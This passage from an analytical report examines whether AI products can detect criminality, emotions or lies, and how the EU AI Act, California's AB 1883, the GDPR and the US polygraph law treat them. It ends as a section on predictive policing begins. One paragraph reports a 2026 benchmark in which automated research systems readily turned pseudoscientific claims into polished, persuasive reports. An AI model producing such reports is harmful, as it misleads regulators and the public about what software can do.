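where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A better program can extract more of what the photograph reveals about the trait but cannot add to it. The inequality leaves open how much a photograph reveals, which researchers have to find out by experiment, and a developer can always add other inputs, such as a voice recording. A claim of impossibility is therefore easier to defend if it specifies the input, as in "impossible from a still photograph".

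Legislators can often restrict a product without settling whether the claimed ability is possible. They need only find that nobody has demonstrated it, and they can reverse that finding if the evidence changes. Critics find this less satisfying than a declaration that the ability is impossible, but a single surprising study is less likely to discredit it.

### Evidence that should change a classification

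Bowyer and colleagues suggest a better test than mugshots for researchers who still believe in criminality detection. The software would have to distinguish identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. Someone other than the researchers would hold the test images and limit the number of attempts. Success would be surprising and worth explaining, but it would not establish that the software detects criminality, because prison might have changed one twin's face and the meaning of "criminal" would still vary between states. A seller would also have to define a trait that people can establish without the software.

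If the obstacle is bad data, the evidence should be new records that somebody has checked for accuracy, since a larger model trained on the same records would learn the same errors. A product like ScaleFactor's needs a demonstration in which no hidden staff do the work.

A seller can correct an overstated claim by narrowing it to fit the results, but the new limits have to be where users will see them. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-matching product on members of Congress at its default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence. But it had promoted the product with settings of 80% or 85%, and its advice to raise them was buried in manuals. At least one police customer said it had not known about the advice.

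Failed tests alone cannot prove a task impossible. An apparent success that disappears once researchers control for camera angle, clothing and the source of the images is stronger evidence against a claimed ability, because it suggests the software was never detecting the trait.

Published papers deserve less weight than they used to. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven automated research systems on 200 pseudoscientific claims, each paired with supposed evidence, and found that the systems readily turned them into polished, persuasive reports. A vendor can now produce papers supporting its claims at almost no cost, so a regulator should ask for the images and labels behind a study and have an independent party run the software on new images.

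## Emotion recognition

Labels are also the weak point of emotion recognition software, because they usually record what an onlooker thought the person felt rather than what the person actually felt. Critics disagree about whether the task is possible at all, but they can draw on many experiments.

### From a face to a label

A typical system starts with video of a face, a recording of a voice, or signals from the body such as posture or heart rate. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, describe software that finds the face in a video and tracks it from frame to frame. A neural network then turns each frame into 1,024 numbers that describe the face, follows how those numbers change over up to a second, and gives a score for each of 30 labels. To provide the training data, English speakers in India watched 247,292 YouTube clips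 and chose every expression category that seemed to apply. They gave 342,546 ratings, an average of fewer than two per clip.

Each score predicts the share of such raters who would choose the label, so a score of 0.8 for boredom means that about eight in ten would probably call the face bored. A manager who sees "80% bored" beside an employee's name will probably take it as a fact about the employee, and vendors have encouraged that reading. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence on faces, quotes Microsoft's 2018 description of its emotion software. Microsoft presented emotions such as contempt and fear as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

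Software is more reliable when it only detects facial movement. Researchers often describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, in which trained coders note which muscles have moved without guessing why. Barrett and colleagues report that programs matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed images taken from the front. When 38 programs competed on everyday images in 2017, accuracy fell below 83%. Today's programs are probably better, but detecting a scowl, even perfectly, does not establish why the person is scowling.

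### Raters' labels and people's own reports

Barrett and colleagues point out that what researchers call accuracy is often just agreement between judges. Researchers rely on judges largely because no bodily measurement reliably identifies an emotion. Skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and patterns of brain activity linked to anger in one study do not reappear in the next. The usual alternative is to ask people what they feel. Their answers are about the feeling itself, though they may misjudge it or lack the words for it.

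How well raters agree depends partly on how researchers put the question. Barrett and colleagues rate agreement as moderate to strong when people in developed countries pick from a list of emotion words, but only weak to moderate when they choose their own words. Interpretations also vary by culture. Maori in New Zealand and Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers associate with fear as a sign of anger or threat.

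El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured the gap between listeners' and speakers' ratings of emotion. They trained models on podcast recordings labelled by listeners, then tested the models on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. The ratings covered *activation*, from calm to excited, and *valence*, from negative to positive. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no agreement.

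For activation, the audio model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. The listeners' activation ratings did not agree with the speakers' at all, and a model that learns from listeners is unlikely to detect a feeling that they missed. For valence, most models scored about 0.3 against the speakers' reports. Activation is closer than valence to what call-centre stress detectors are claimed to measure, so the activation result is discouraging for such products, although El-Tawil and colleagues did not test any.

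The models did much better when people talked about things that mattered to them. One language model's agreement with speakers on valence reached 0.8 for the monologues with the highest estimated personal significance, but was close to zero for those with the lowest. These figures need some caution, because the same model estimated the significance and the researchers checked only a tenth of its estimates for obvious errors. The model also worked from transcripts, and somebody who describes a parent's death has already conveyed much of the feeling in words.

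General-purpose models that accept images and sound as well as text can now attempt emotion recognition. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) found that such models, used without further training, trailed specialised software on labelled video clips. Models adapted to the task, such as Emotion-LLaMA, narrowed the gap. But even in its better results on one collection of clips, Emotion-LLaMA's scores ranged from 93% for one emotion to 3% for another.

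Newer models have probably improved on these scores, but the labels used for scoring may be wrong. *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models match images with emotions, includes user studies in which people sometimes preferred large models' answers to the official labels. It therefore relabels the images and allows several emotions for each. This should make the test a better guide to what people see in a picture. It can't show whether a model can identify what an employee on a video call is feeling, because the new labels also come from observers.

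### How often people make the expected face

The accuracy of software that reports anger when it detects a scowl depends on how likely a scowling person is to be angry. Most experiments instead measure how often angry people scowl. To calculate the likelihood that a scowling person is angry, a researcher also needs to know how often people scowl when they are not angry and how common anger is among the people observed (its *base rate*).

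In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to provoke an emotion, record how their faces move, and check what they feel, usually by asking. Barrett and colleagues cite a summary of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett and colleagues count 20% to 39% as weak evidence and require at least 70% for strong evidence. They could not say overall how often the same faces appear without the emotion, because most studies do not report it.

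That missing figure makes a large difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes Barrett's estimate that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. Suppose an employee is angry 5% of the time and also scowls during 5% of the remaining time, perhaps when concentrating. The probability that a scowl means anger is then

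(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21

About four in five alerts would be wrong, even if the software never missed a scowl. If the employee scowled only 1% of the time when not angry, 57% of alerts would be correct. A vendor that hasn't measured how often real workers scowl when they aren't angry has no basis for claiming either figure.

Smiles raise the same problem outside the laboratory. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled with raised cheeks, which many people regard as the sign of real happiness. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with somebody. Facing an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

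Durán and Fernández-Dols, whose earlier work had supplied the summary of 76 studies, published a fuller analysis in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). When they counted only complete expressions, emotions and their predicted expressions occurred together at an average rate of 0.13. Including partial expressions raised the rate to 0.23. The strength of the feeling correlated with the strength of the expression at 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, and they concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial expressions.

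### The best case for the technology

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) uses the same numbers to defend the link between emotions and facial signals. It argues that the association is about 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier summaries of research on personality and social behaviour. It adds that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies that would have strengthened the link.

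Much of this dispute is about what "reliably" should mean. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, which is what a psychologist wants to know. But it is too weak for a manager to act on, because software relying on it would correctly pick which of two people felt an emotion more strongly only about 60% of the time, by the same formula used for personality scores.

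The most impressive evidence for emotion recognition comes from Cowen and colleagues, some of whom worked for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-related AI. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos and asked participants what they had felt. Facial expressions pooled across many viewers predicted the average reported feeling about each video well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. A film studio could use this to learn how audiences respond to a scene.

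With a recording of only one viewer, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.14. These figures may understate how much a face reveals about that person's feelings, since the software was predicting how the average viewer felt. Cowen and colleagues leave open how well it could predict an individual's own feelings. On the other hand, they had told participants to use their faces expressively, which employees at their desks are not told to do.

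Their comparison of countries also partly supports the defenders. A model trained on American faces could not predict feelings in Japan, with a correlation of 0.01. The correlation rose to 0.67 once the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country tended to move their faces, so a vendor selling such a model in Japan would need to make the same adjustment. The improvement suggests that expressions have similar meanings in the two countries but differ in intensity, although the Japanese sample had only 61 people.

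Defenders also want researchers to look beyond the face, and a commentary on the 2019 review proposed studying voices, head movements and body movements, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Context also helps people interpret faces. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors responded to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent and distinctive facial expressions. People judged the photographs differently when they saw the scenario. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett uses a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams that is easy to misread until the full photograph shows her celebrating a win over her sister.

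A model given the whole photograph, the sound of the conversation and the words spoken might avoid many such mistakes. Evidence that isolated faces are poor guides to emotion therefore doesn't show that every future system will fail. The developer of such a model would still have to test it against a better measure of emotion than onlookers' opinions.

### Place and purpose in the AI Act

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their *biometric data*, meaning personal data derived through technical processing from their bodies or behaviour. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission's guidelines also apply the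 ban to recruitment and admissions. Elsewhere, emotion recognition systems are high-risk, so their providers will have to meet the Act's requirements from December 2027.

Recital 44 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for the ban. One is the imbalance of power at work and in education. The other is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, including their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues named the same three shortcomings in 2019, in almost the same words.

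Yet the ban applies whether or not a particular system has these shortcomings. It prevents an employer from using even a highly accurate emotion detector, but allows a shop to use a worthless one on its customers, subject to the high-risk rules when they begin to apply. The science is no stronger in shops or at borders than in offices, so its weakness is a poor explanation for where the ban applies. The imbalance of power is a better one, although a traveller facing a border guard also has little power.

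### Where the ban stops

Because the definition requires biometric data, the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text, such as when an employer scans staff emails for frustration. This is odd, because El-Tawil and colleagues found that their language models generally predicted speakers' valence from transcripts better than the audio model did from their voices. It is less clear how the ban would apply to an employer who records calls, transcribes them and analyses only the words.

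The meaning of "biometric data" is also open to dispute. EU data protection law uses the term only for data that can uniquely identify someone. The Commission's guidelines do not apply that condition to the ban, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act's preamble calls for reading the two definitions together. If a court applied the condition, many emotion detectors would fall outside the ban because they analyse a face or voice but cannot identify the person.

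A haulage company may use software that detects when its drivers are tired, because fatigue counts as a physical state rather than an emotion. This distinction is easier to draw in law than in software, since drooping eyelids could mean tiredness or boredom.

Software may also report that somebody is smiling, frowning or raising their voice, provided nobody uses it to infer an emotion. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise scientists to call a smile a smile unless there is good evidence that it expresses happiness. But a hotel could use the software to count its receptionists' smiles and leave the manager to decide from the counts who is unhappy. If the hotel bought the software for that purpose, the ban should apply, even though inspecting the software alone would show only that it counts smiles.

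Monitoring customers creates another difficulty because a camera over a shop counter also films the cashier. The guidelines require the employer to ensure that the system tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards, but they give little detail on how to do this. Separating customers' faces or voices from employees' may be easy enough, but it is harder to stop a manager from using customers' anger to judge the employee who served them.

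The ban also mentions emotions but not intentions, although the definition in Article 3(39) includes both. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face on video calls and predicts that they plan to resign. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions, but that is far from certain from the text. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that infers emotions only as a secondary feature.

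The title of Prégent (2025), *Is there not an obvious loophole in the AI act's ban*, suggests that the ban has an obvious gap. On a plain reading of the Act, the most likely candidate is the exception for medical and safety reasons, because an employer can describe a great deal of monitoring as concern for staff. The guidelines are meant to close this gap by limiting therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and safety uses to protecting life and health, not preventing fraud or theft. They also exclude general monitoring of stress or burnout, so an employer in the EU could not defend a stress detector on the grounds that it plays agents a soothing video. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read the exception more broadly.

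### California's AB 1883

California enacted its own ban on 30 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) states that employers may not use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect data from employees' nervous systems. The law covers private and public employers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees* (2026).

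The Californian ban is broader than the European one in that it is not limited to biometric data, so it would seem to cover software that searches employees' messages for signs of anger. It is narrower in that it applies to employers but not to the companies that sell the tools. It also appears to leave out job applicants, because it defines an employee as a person employed by an employer. It covers schools only as employers, so it does not protect their pupils.

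The ban has no medical exception, and its safety clause is ambiguous. Under the clause, the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the prohibited uses. This could permit emotion recognition for safety or, as Barnes & Thornburg read it, merely confirm that ordinary safety cameras remain legal. A separate exemption covers work on aircraft and on national security, military, space or defence products, but only where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

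The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, so the maximum total depends on how courts count violations. If an employer monitored 200 call-centre workers on 250 days, the maximum would be $100,000 at one violation per worker, or $25 million at one per worker per day. The EU's maximum fine, which rises with worldwide turnover, is a more predictable threat to a large company.

*AB 1883* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier and broader version of the bill, also opens with a different concern, arguing that workers should not have to trade their privacy for a job. On that argument, evidence that emotion recognition works would not justify repealing the ban.

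### The Budapest Bank decision

The Hungarian authority that fined Budapest Bank in 2022 could not rely on either ban. It applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which requires an organisation to have a lawful reason for processing personal data and to tell people what it does with them. According to the notice that the EDPB republished, the bank had not told callers about the emotion analysis and had no technical means of letting them object. The bank had itself assessed the risk to callers' fundamental rights as high but had taken no effective steps to reduce it.

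The software's performance also counted against the bank. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR fine* reports that the authority criticised how poorly the software predicted customers' emotions. The authority considered emotion analysis acceptable only in rare cases where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some treatment of patients. Accuracy mattered because a company that relies on its *legitimate interests* under the GDPR must weigh them against people's rights, and a tool that doesn't work offers little benefit. But the authority did not need to establish an error rate before acting.

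CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* explains that the bank also used the results to rate its call-handling staff. The authority wanted a separate balancing of interests for these employees because of their subordinate position. The case therefore covered both the employees whom Article 5(1)(f) now protects and the customers it does not. The drawback is that data protection law requires a fresh assessment of each company's reasons and safeguards, whereas a ban sets the same rule for every employer in advance.

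### If accuracy had been the test

Suppose legislators had instead allowed emotion recognition at work whenever a system was at least 80% accurate. Whether a system passed would depend on what counted as a correct answer. If that was the label most raters chose, a vendor could test its software on posed, well-lit faces and might well pass. An employer could then use the software on staff, although nobody had shown that it detected their feelings.

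Testing systems against people's own reports would be much stricter. Voice software that claimed to measure activation would probably fail, as would most readings of a single face. But a system that analysed what employees said about their health, families or fears might eventually pass. The rule would then let employers monitor the conversations that employees have most reason to keep private. A ban based on purpose prevents this, at least when the system uses biometric data.

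Where the EU regulates emotion recognition instead of banning it, it will still have to decide how to measure accuracy. Once the high-risk requirements apply, the provider of an emotion detector for shops or border posts will have to document how well it performs. Neither the definition in Article 3(39) nor the reasons in Recital 44 specify whether the detector's output should be compared with raters' labels or with what the people themselves feel. If authorities accept raters' labels, a provider could truthfully report high accuracy for a system that gives a border guard almost no information about what a traveller feels.

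## Lie detection

A border guard interested in a traveller's feelings usually wants to know whether the traveller is lying. Lie detection software therefore has to make one more inference than an emotion detector. It must infer a state such as fear or mental effort from a signal, and then infer a lie from that state. Lie detection is easier to test in one respect, because testers can often check whether a statement was true, while nobody can check what a person feels. But the inference from a state to a lie is weak, because honest people get frightened too.

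### What the machines measure

A polygraph records breathing, heart activity and the skin's electrical conductivity while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then judges from the charts whether the person lied. The most thorough review of the method is still the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the US government's scientific advisers wrote mainly to assess the screening of staff with access to secrets. The review found that fear of being judged a liar tends to change the readings, but innocent people can feel that fear too, as can anyone anxious about the test itself. There is also some evidence that truthful people react in the way examiners expect of liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. Because the body's responses are themselves ambiguous, the advisers expected better technique to bring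 only modest gains.

The polygraph has some ability to detect lies, but that ability is overstated. The National Research Council drew on 57 studies, typically of mock crimes, and concluded that tests about a specific incident distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". The median accuracy index in the laboratory data was 0.86, which means that if one picks a liar and a truthful person at random, the liar's chart looks more deceptive about 86% of the time. Real tests are almost certainly less accurate, since the participants in the studies had little to lose and few of them had trained to beat the machine.

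Voice stress analysis has a weaker record. Its sellers assume that lying causes stress and that stress changes the pitch of the voice or produces tiny tremors in it. In *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) conclude from earlier research that the method performs no better than chance. They were developing a rival product, but they cite other people's research.

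Their own system films small movements of the face, which are only loosely connected to feelings, a problem it shares with emotion recognition. Other software examines only words. Liars may give fewer details, or details that nobody could verify, but an honest person with a poor memory may do the same, and a careful liar can borrow details from a real event. Researchers have not yet found a signal, in the body or in language, that appears only when people lie.

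### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

An imperfect test can still be useful, depending on how many of the people who take it are lying. The National Research Council's advisers imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than they thought the research justified. An agency can set the test to fail people on weak signs of deception or only on strong ones.

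| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Tuned to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail. The chance that any one of them is a spy is

8 / (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200. The agency has caught most of its spies, but it can't tell which of the 1,606 they are without investigating everybody.

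The stricter setting passes nearly all the innocent employees. Only 41 people fail, and the chance that any one of them is a spy rises to 2/41, or about 1 in 20. But eight of the ten spies also pass and keep their access to secrets. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this version classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, though a test that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly.

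The cause is the low base rate. In the first setting the test fails 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people. If detectives used it on a group of suspects of whom half were guilty, the chance that somebody who failed was guilty would be

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.16) ≈ 0.83

The same machine, with the same error rates, would now be correct for five in six of the people it flagged. A single accuracy figure therefore can't show that a lie detector is good enough, because that also depends on who takes the test.

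Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive. No such test exists for lying. The National Research Council's advisers concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening, and that a failed test should at most lead to a detailed investigation. The US Department of Energy later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces false accusations, but each accusation is more likely to be correct only if spies are more common in the posts still tested.

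### When people believe in the machine

A lie detector can change what people do even if it can't detect lies. In *bogus pipeline* experiments, psychologists connect participants to an impressive but fake machine and persuade them that it can reveal their true attitudes. Participants who believe this tend to admit to more of the opinions and conduct they would rather hide.

The National Research Council's advisers thought polygraph screening probably deters some security violations, puts off some unsuitable applicants and brings out some admissions. They attributed these effects to people's beliefs about the test, whatever its accuracy, so a false claim about a machine can lead people to make genuine confessions.

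A lie detector can also mislead the people who rely on its result. MIT Technology Review describes how Mervilus offered to take a polygraph after the victim of a knifepoint robbery identified him from a distance. His mother died days before the test, he was distraught when he took it, and he failed. The officer who ran the test told the court that the device was a reliable "truth indicator", and the jury convicted Mervilus.

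*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) measured how an algorithm changes people's readiness to accuse others of lying. The researchers trained a language model on 1,536 true and false statements about weekend plans. It classified 67% correctly, catching 81% of the lies but also labelling 47% of the true statements as lies. Then 2,040 people each judged one statement, knowing that half the statements were false and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

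People who judged alone accused the writer in 19% of cases. When everyone was shown the algorithm's verdict, accusations rose to 30% and the share of correct judgements rose from 46% to 56%. Another group could buy the verdict for five pence, and about a third did. When the verdict was that the statement was a lie, 85% of buyers accused the writer, compared with 40% of people who had been shown the same verdict without asking. Von Schenk and colleagues also withheld the verdict from one group of people who asked for it. They were not significantly more likely to accuse than people who hadn't asked, so the buyers were probably not just more suspicious by nature.

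The finding does not hold for everybody. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, wrongly rejecting an AI's confident accusations. In von Schenk's experiment, people who received verdicts they hadn't requested ignored most of the accusations. A police force that buys a lie detector resembles the people who paid for verdicts, but an officer ordered to use it may be more like those who didn't.

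A rule could count confessions and deterrence as benefits of the polygraph. A security agency can argue that it gains something if one spy is too frightened to apply, even if the charts can't reveal lies. But the advisers also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other precautions and lose skilled staff. The benefits also shrink as people learn how the test performs, and a foreign intelligence service has every reason to find out. A regulator who counted them would have an interest in keeping the public misinformed, which is hard to reconcile with requiring vendors to disclose error rates.

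The reasonable course is to accept a confession when it leads to independent evidence, such as stolen documents, but not to treat it as evidence that the lie detector is accurate. An agency that wants to claim accuracy could compare its detector with an equally impressive box that does nothing. If the box produced as many admissions, the agency would have no reason to use the detector's verdicts against anybody.

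### iBorderCtrl

Between 2016 and 2019 the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million project to speed up border checks. It included a lie detector for travellers from outside the EU. They would answer questions from a computer-generated border guard at home, by webcam, and software would score their answers for a human guard to consider at the border. The project called the facial movements it looked for "biomarkers of deceit" (quoted in Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019).

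O'Shea and colleagues, who developed the lie detector, tested it on 32 people. Seventeen received false identities and packed a suitcase in which an assistant had hidden an item such as a packet of soap powder, which stood in for drugs. The other 15 packed harmless items and told the truth. The software tracked 38 features, such as whether the left eye was half closed, and a neural network learned which combinations went with lying. The developers consider it a strength that the network doesn't rely on any psychologist's theory of which gestures betray a liar. But without such a theory, it is unclear what the network learned. The deceptive participants had to remember an invented life story, so the network might have learned to detect the effort of recalling it.

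When the network had already seen other moments from the same people's interviews, it was about 97% accurate. On people it had never seen, which is what a border requires, accuracy fell to 74% for liars and 76% for truthful people. Those averages come from nine tests, each on one liar and one truthful person, and the results for the liars ranged from 10% to 100%. A rough 95% confidence interval for their average is

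73.7 ± 2.31 × 34.3/√9 ≈ 73.7 ± 26.4

where 34.3 is the standard deviation of the nine results. The interval runs from 47% to 100%, so for liars the experiment can't exclude a coin toss. As The Intercept (2019) reported, the researchers acknowledged that their sample had too few women and too few Asian or Arabic participants, which is awkward in a system for screening foreigners.

If the averages are nevertheless right and 1 in 1,000 travellers lies, then out of 100,000 travellers the software would flag 74 of the 100 liars and about 24,400 honest people. A guard who acted on every flag would question about 330 honest travellers for each liar.

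Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, discuss two objections to the system. The first is that psychologists disagree about the theory behind it. Minkin and Brandner don't think this is decisive, since a detector that reliably told lies from truth could be worth using even if nobody agreed on why it worked. Their second objection is that the system isn't accurate enough, and they compare it with a study in which trained parole officers reached 76.7%. That comparison is rather generous to people, because summaries of the wider research find that professionals, too, often do little better than chance. The stronger point is that the project never published the results of the trials it also ran in Hungary, Latvia and Greece.

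Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. According to his *iBorderCtrl*, the agency that funded the project argued that a method need not be scientifically recognised to receive EU money. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the public could see parts of the documents about the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. It also ruled that the companies' commercial interests justified withholding information about this particular system, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination.

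Breyer appealed and lost in September 2023, but De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains that the Court of Justice corrected part of the lower court's reasoning. The lower court had treated the companies' duty to respect fundamental rights as an answer to worries about those rights, and the Court of Justice replied that a duty to obey the law doesn't show that anybody has obeyed it. Breyer also reports that the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not evaluated the system's error rate or whether it differed between groups. Even full disclosure might therefore not have revealed whether the lie detector worked. Regulators would have had no evidence on which to apply a rule that covered only demonstrated capabilities, but the project's public description was enough to identify the system as a lie detector.

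### Reading lies from text

In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies from words alone. They combined results from 3,653 computer models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% on sets in which half the statements were lies. Large language models, which have raised hopes in the field because they can process thousands of statements, did no better than much simpler programs. People who score statements by hand with the best established checklists reach about 70%.

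This convergence could mean that words contain only limited evidence of lying, in which case better software won't help. It could also reflect poor data. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. About a quarter relied on indirect evidence of who was lying, such as a court's decision or an observer's impression, and the labels used for emotion recognition have the same weakness. Performance also fell by about five percentage points when researchers tested a model on a different collection of statements from the one it had learned from, as would always be the case in police use. Loconte and colleagues mostly blame research methods, so they don't rule out improvement.

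General chatbots with no special training do much worse. Markowitz and Levine's *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) had four language models judge 700 statements, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and denials of cheating. In half of the 39,200 judgements, the model could first consult the main writings on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with these writings and 54.6% without them, which is about what untrained people achieve.

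The theories did change how suspicious the models were, though their accuracy hardly changed. The models called 32% of the statements true with one theory and 88% with another. An employer who pastes interview transcripts into a chatbot could therefore get most applicants labelled honest or dishonest by changing the theory it was given. None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026, and stronger ones may well do better. But that would have to be tested on statements already known to be true or false, which the employer in this example doesn't have.

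### A ban defined by use

The United States restricted lie detectors at work long before this software existed. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 workers a year had suffered consequences after wrongly failing polygraphs. Congress responded with the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (U.S. Code, 1988), which forbids most private employers to request or even suggest a lie detector test, use the results of one, or punish a worker who refuses. Workers can sue, and an employer can't make them sign these rights away.

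The Act defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or any similar device that somebody uses for "rendering a diagnostic opinion" about a person's honesty. The definition depends on how the employer uses the device, not on how accurate it is or how the manufacturer describes it, so a vendor can't avoid the Act by calling its product a "trust assistant" or by improving it. The definition still works well for software that analyses voices. A chatbot that judges honesty from transcripts meets the use requirement, but a court would have to decide whether it is "similar" to a polygraph.

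The exemptions only partly fit the base-rate arithmetic. An employer investigating a theft may ask a worker to take a polygraph test if the worker had access to the property and is reasonably suspected of involvement. Both conditions raise the proportion of guilty people among those tested, and a polygraph is most informative in such groups. The employer also needs additional evidence before dismissing anyone, although the grounds for the original suspicion can count as that evidence.

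But the Act also lets security firms and drug manufacturers test some job applicants who are under no suspicion, and it doesn't apply to government employers, so screening for spies remained legal. The National Research Council later found that use unjustified. By 2002, Mother Jones reported, 62% of American police departments required applicants to take a polygraph. The exemptions for private employers cover only the polygraph, so voice stress analysers stay banned even in a theft inquiry. This is the only place where the Act appears to treat one machine as more trustworthy than another.

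### The AI Act's polygraph entries

The EU's AI Act nearly reverses the American law's coverage. Annex III lists "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk when they are intended for use by law enforcement or by migration, asylum and border authorities. Neither entry covers private employers, though the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace may apply to them if the tool treats fear as a sign of lying. The EU rules depend on the system's intended purpose, rather than on the user's conduct as in the American law.

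In its 2026 draft guidelines, the European Commission reads "similar tools" broadly to include voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging and software that interprets facial micro-expressions or speech. One of its examples, a system that gives border guards a "supplementary credibility indicator" during an interview, closely resembles iBorderCtrl. As with hiring tools, it makes no difference that a person makes the final decision, because officers may rely too much on the software.

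The polygraph entry does not cover software that transcribes a police interview and marks where the speaker's tone changes, provided the software draws no conclusion about truthfulness. This is the same problem as with the hotel that counts smiles, because a detective who sees a mark beside "I was at home" will probably draw the conclusion without the software's help. Tools that assess a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements come under a neighbouring entry on the reliability of evidence, even if they analyse only words and measure nothing in the body. Jones Day (2026) expects market surveillance authorities to treat the guidelines as a benchmark.

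### Restraint or endorsement

People who see the listing as a restraint can point to the high-risk duties that begin in December 2027, including documented accuracy and human oversight. The Commission also stresses that a listing doesn't make a use lawful, since fundamental rights, data protection law or national law may still forbid it. A police force that wanted an AI polygraph would need a separate legal basis. If legislators had left lie detectors off the list, authorities could have bought them with fewer checks.

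The opposing view is that regulating a tool makes it look as if it works. The draft gives this view some support, because it describes the high-risk requirements as a way to ensure that systems "perform accurately and as intended" and says that the approach promotes trust and the uptake of AI in sensitive areas. That is a sensible aim for software that reads X-rays. But trust in a lie detector is what leads people to confess when tested and to accuse others based on its results, so a law that increased this trust without improving accuracy would give the machine more influence without making it more reliable. The worry resembles the complaint about criti-hype, except that here the endorsement would come from a regulator.

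Which view proves right will depend largely on the evidence that authorities accept. If they accept an average accuracy of 75% on role-played lies, a product like iBorderCtrl's could pass, and its vendor could cite the approval in reply to critics. If they ask how many honest travellers it would flag for each liar at a real border, the provider would need field results of the kind that iBorderCtrl never published, and few products would pass. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number. Legislators would have done better to ban the use of lie detectors in decisions about individuals until somebody supplies those field results. The 1988 Act already bans most such use by private employers, regardless of the evidence.

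## Predictive policing

Predictive policing software forecasts crime, but a police force can usually check the forecasts only against its own records. Those records contain only the crimes that people report or officers come across, and the amount of crime they miss varies between neighbourhoods.

### Places, people and reoffending

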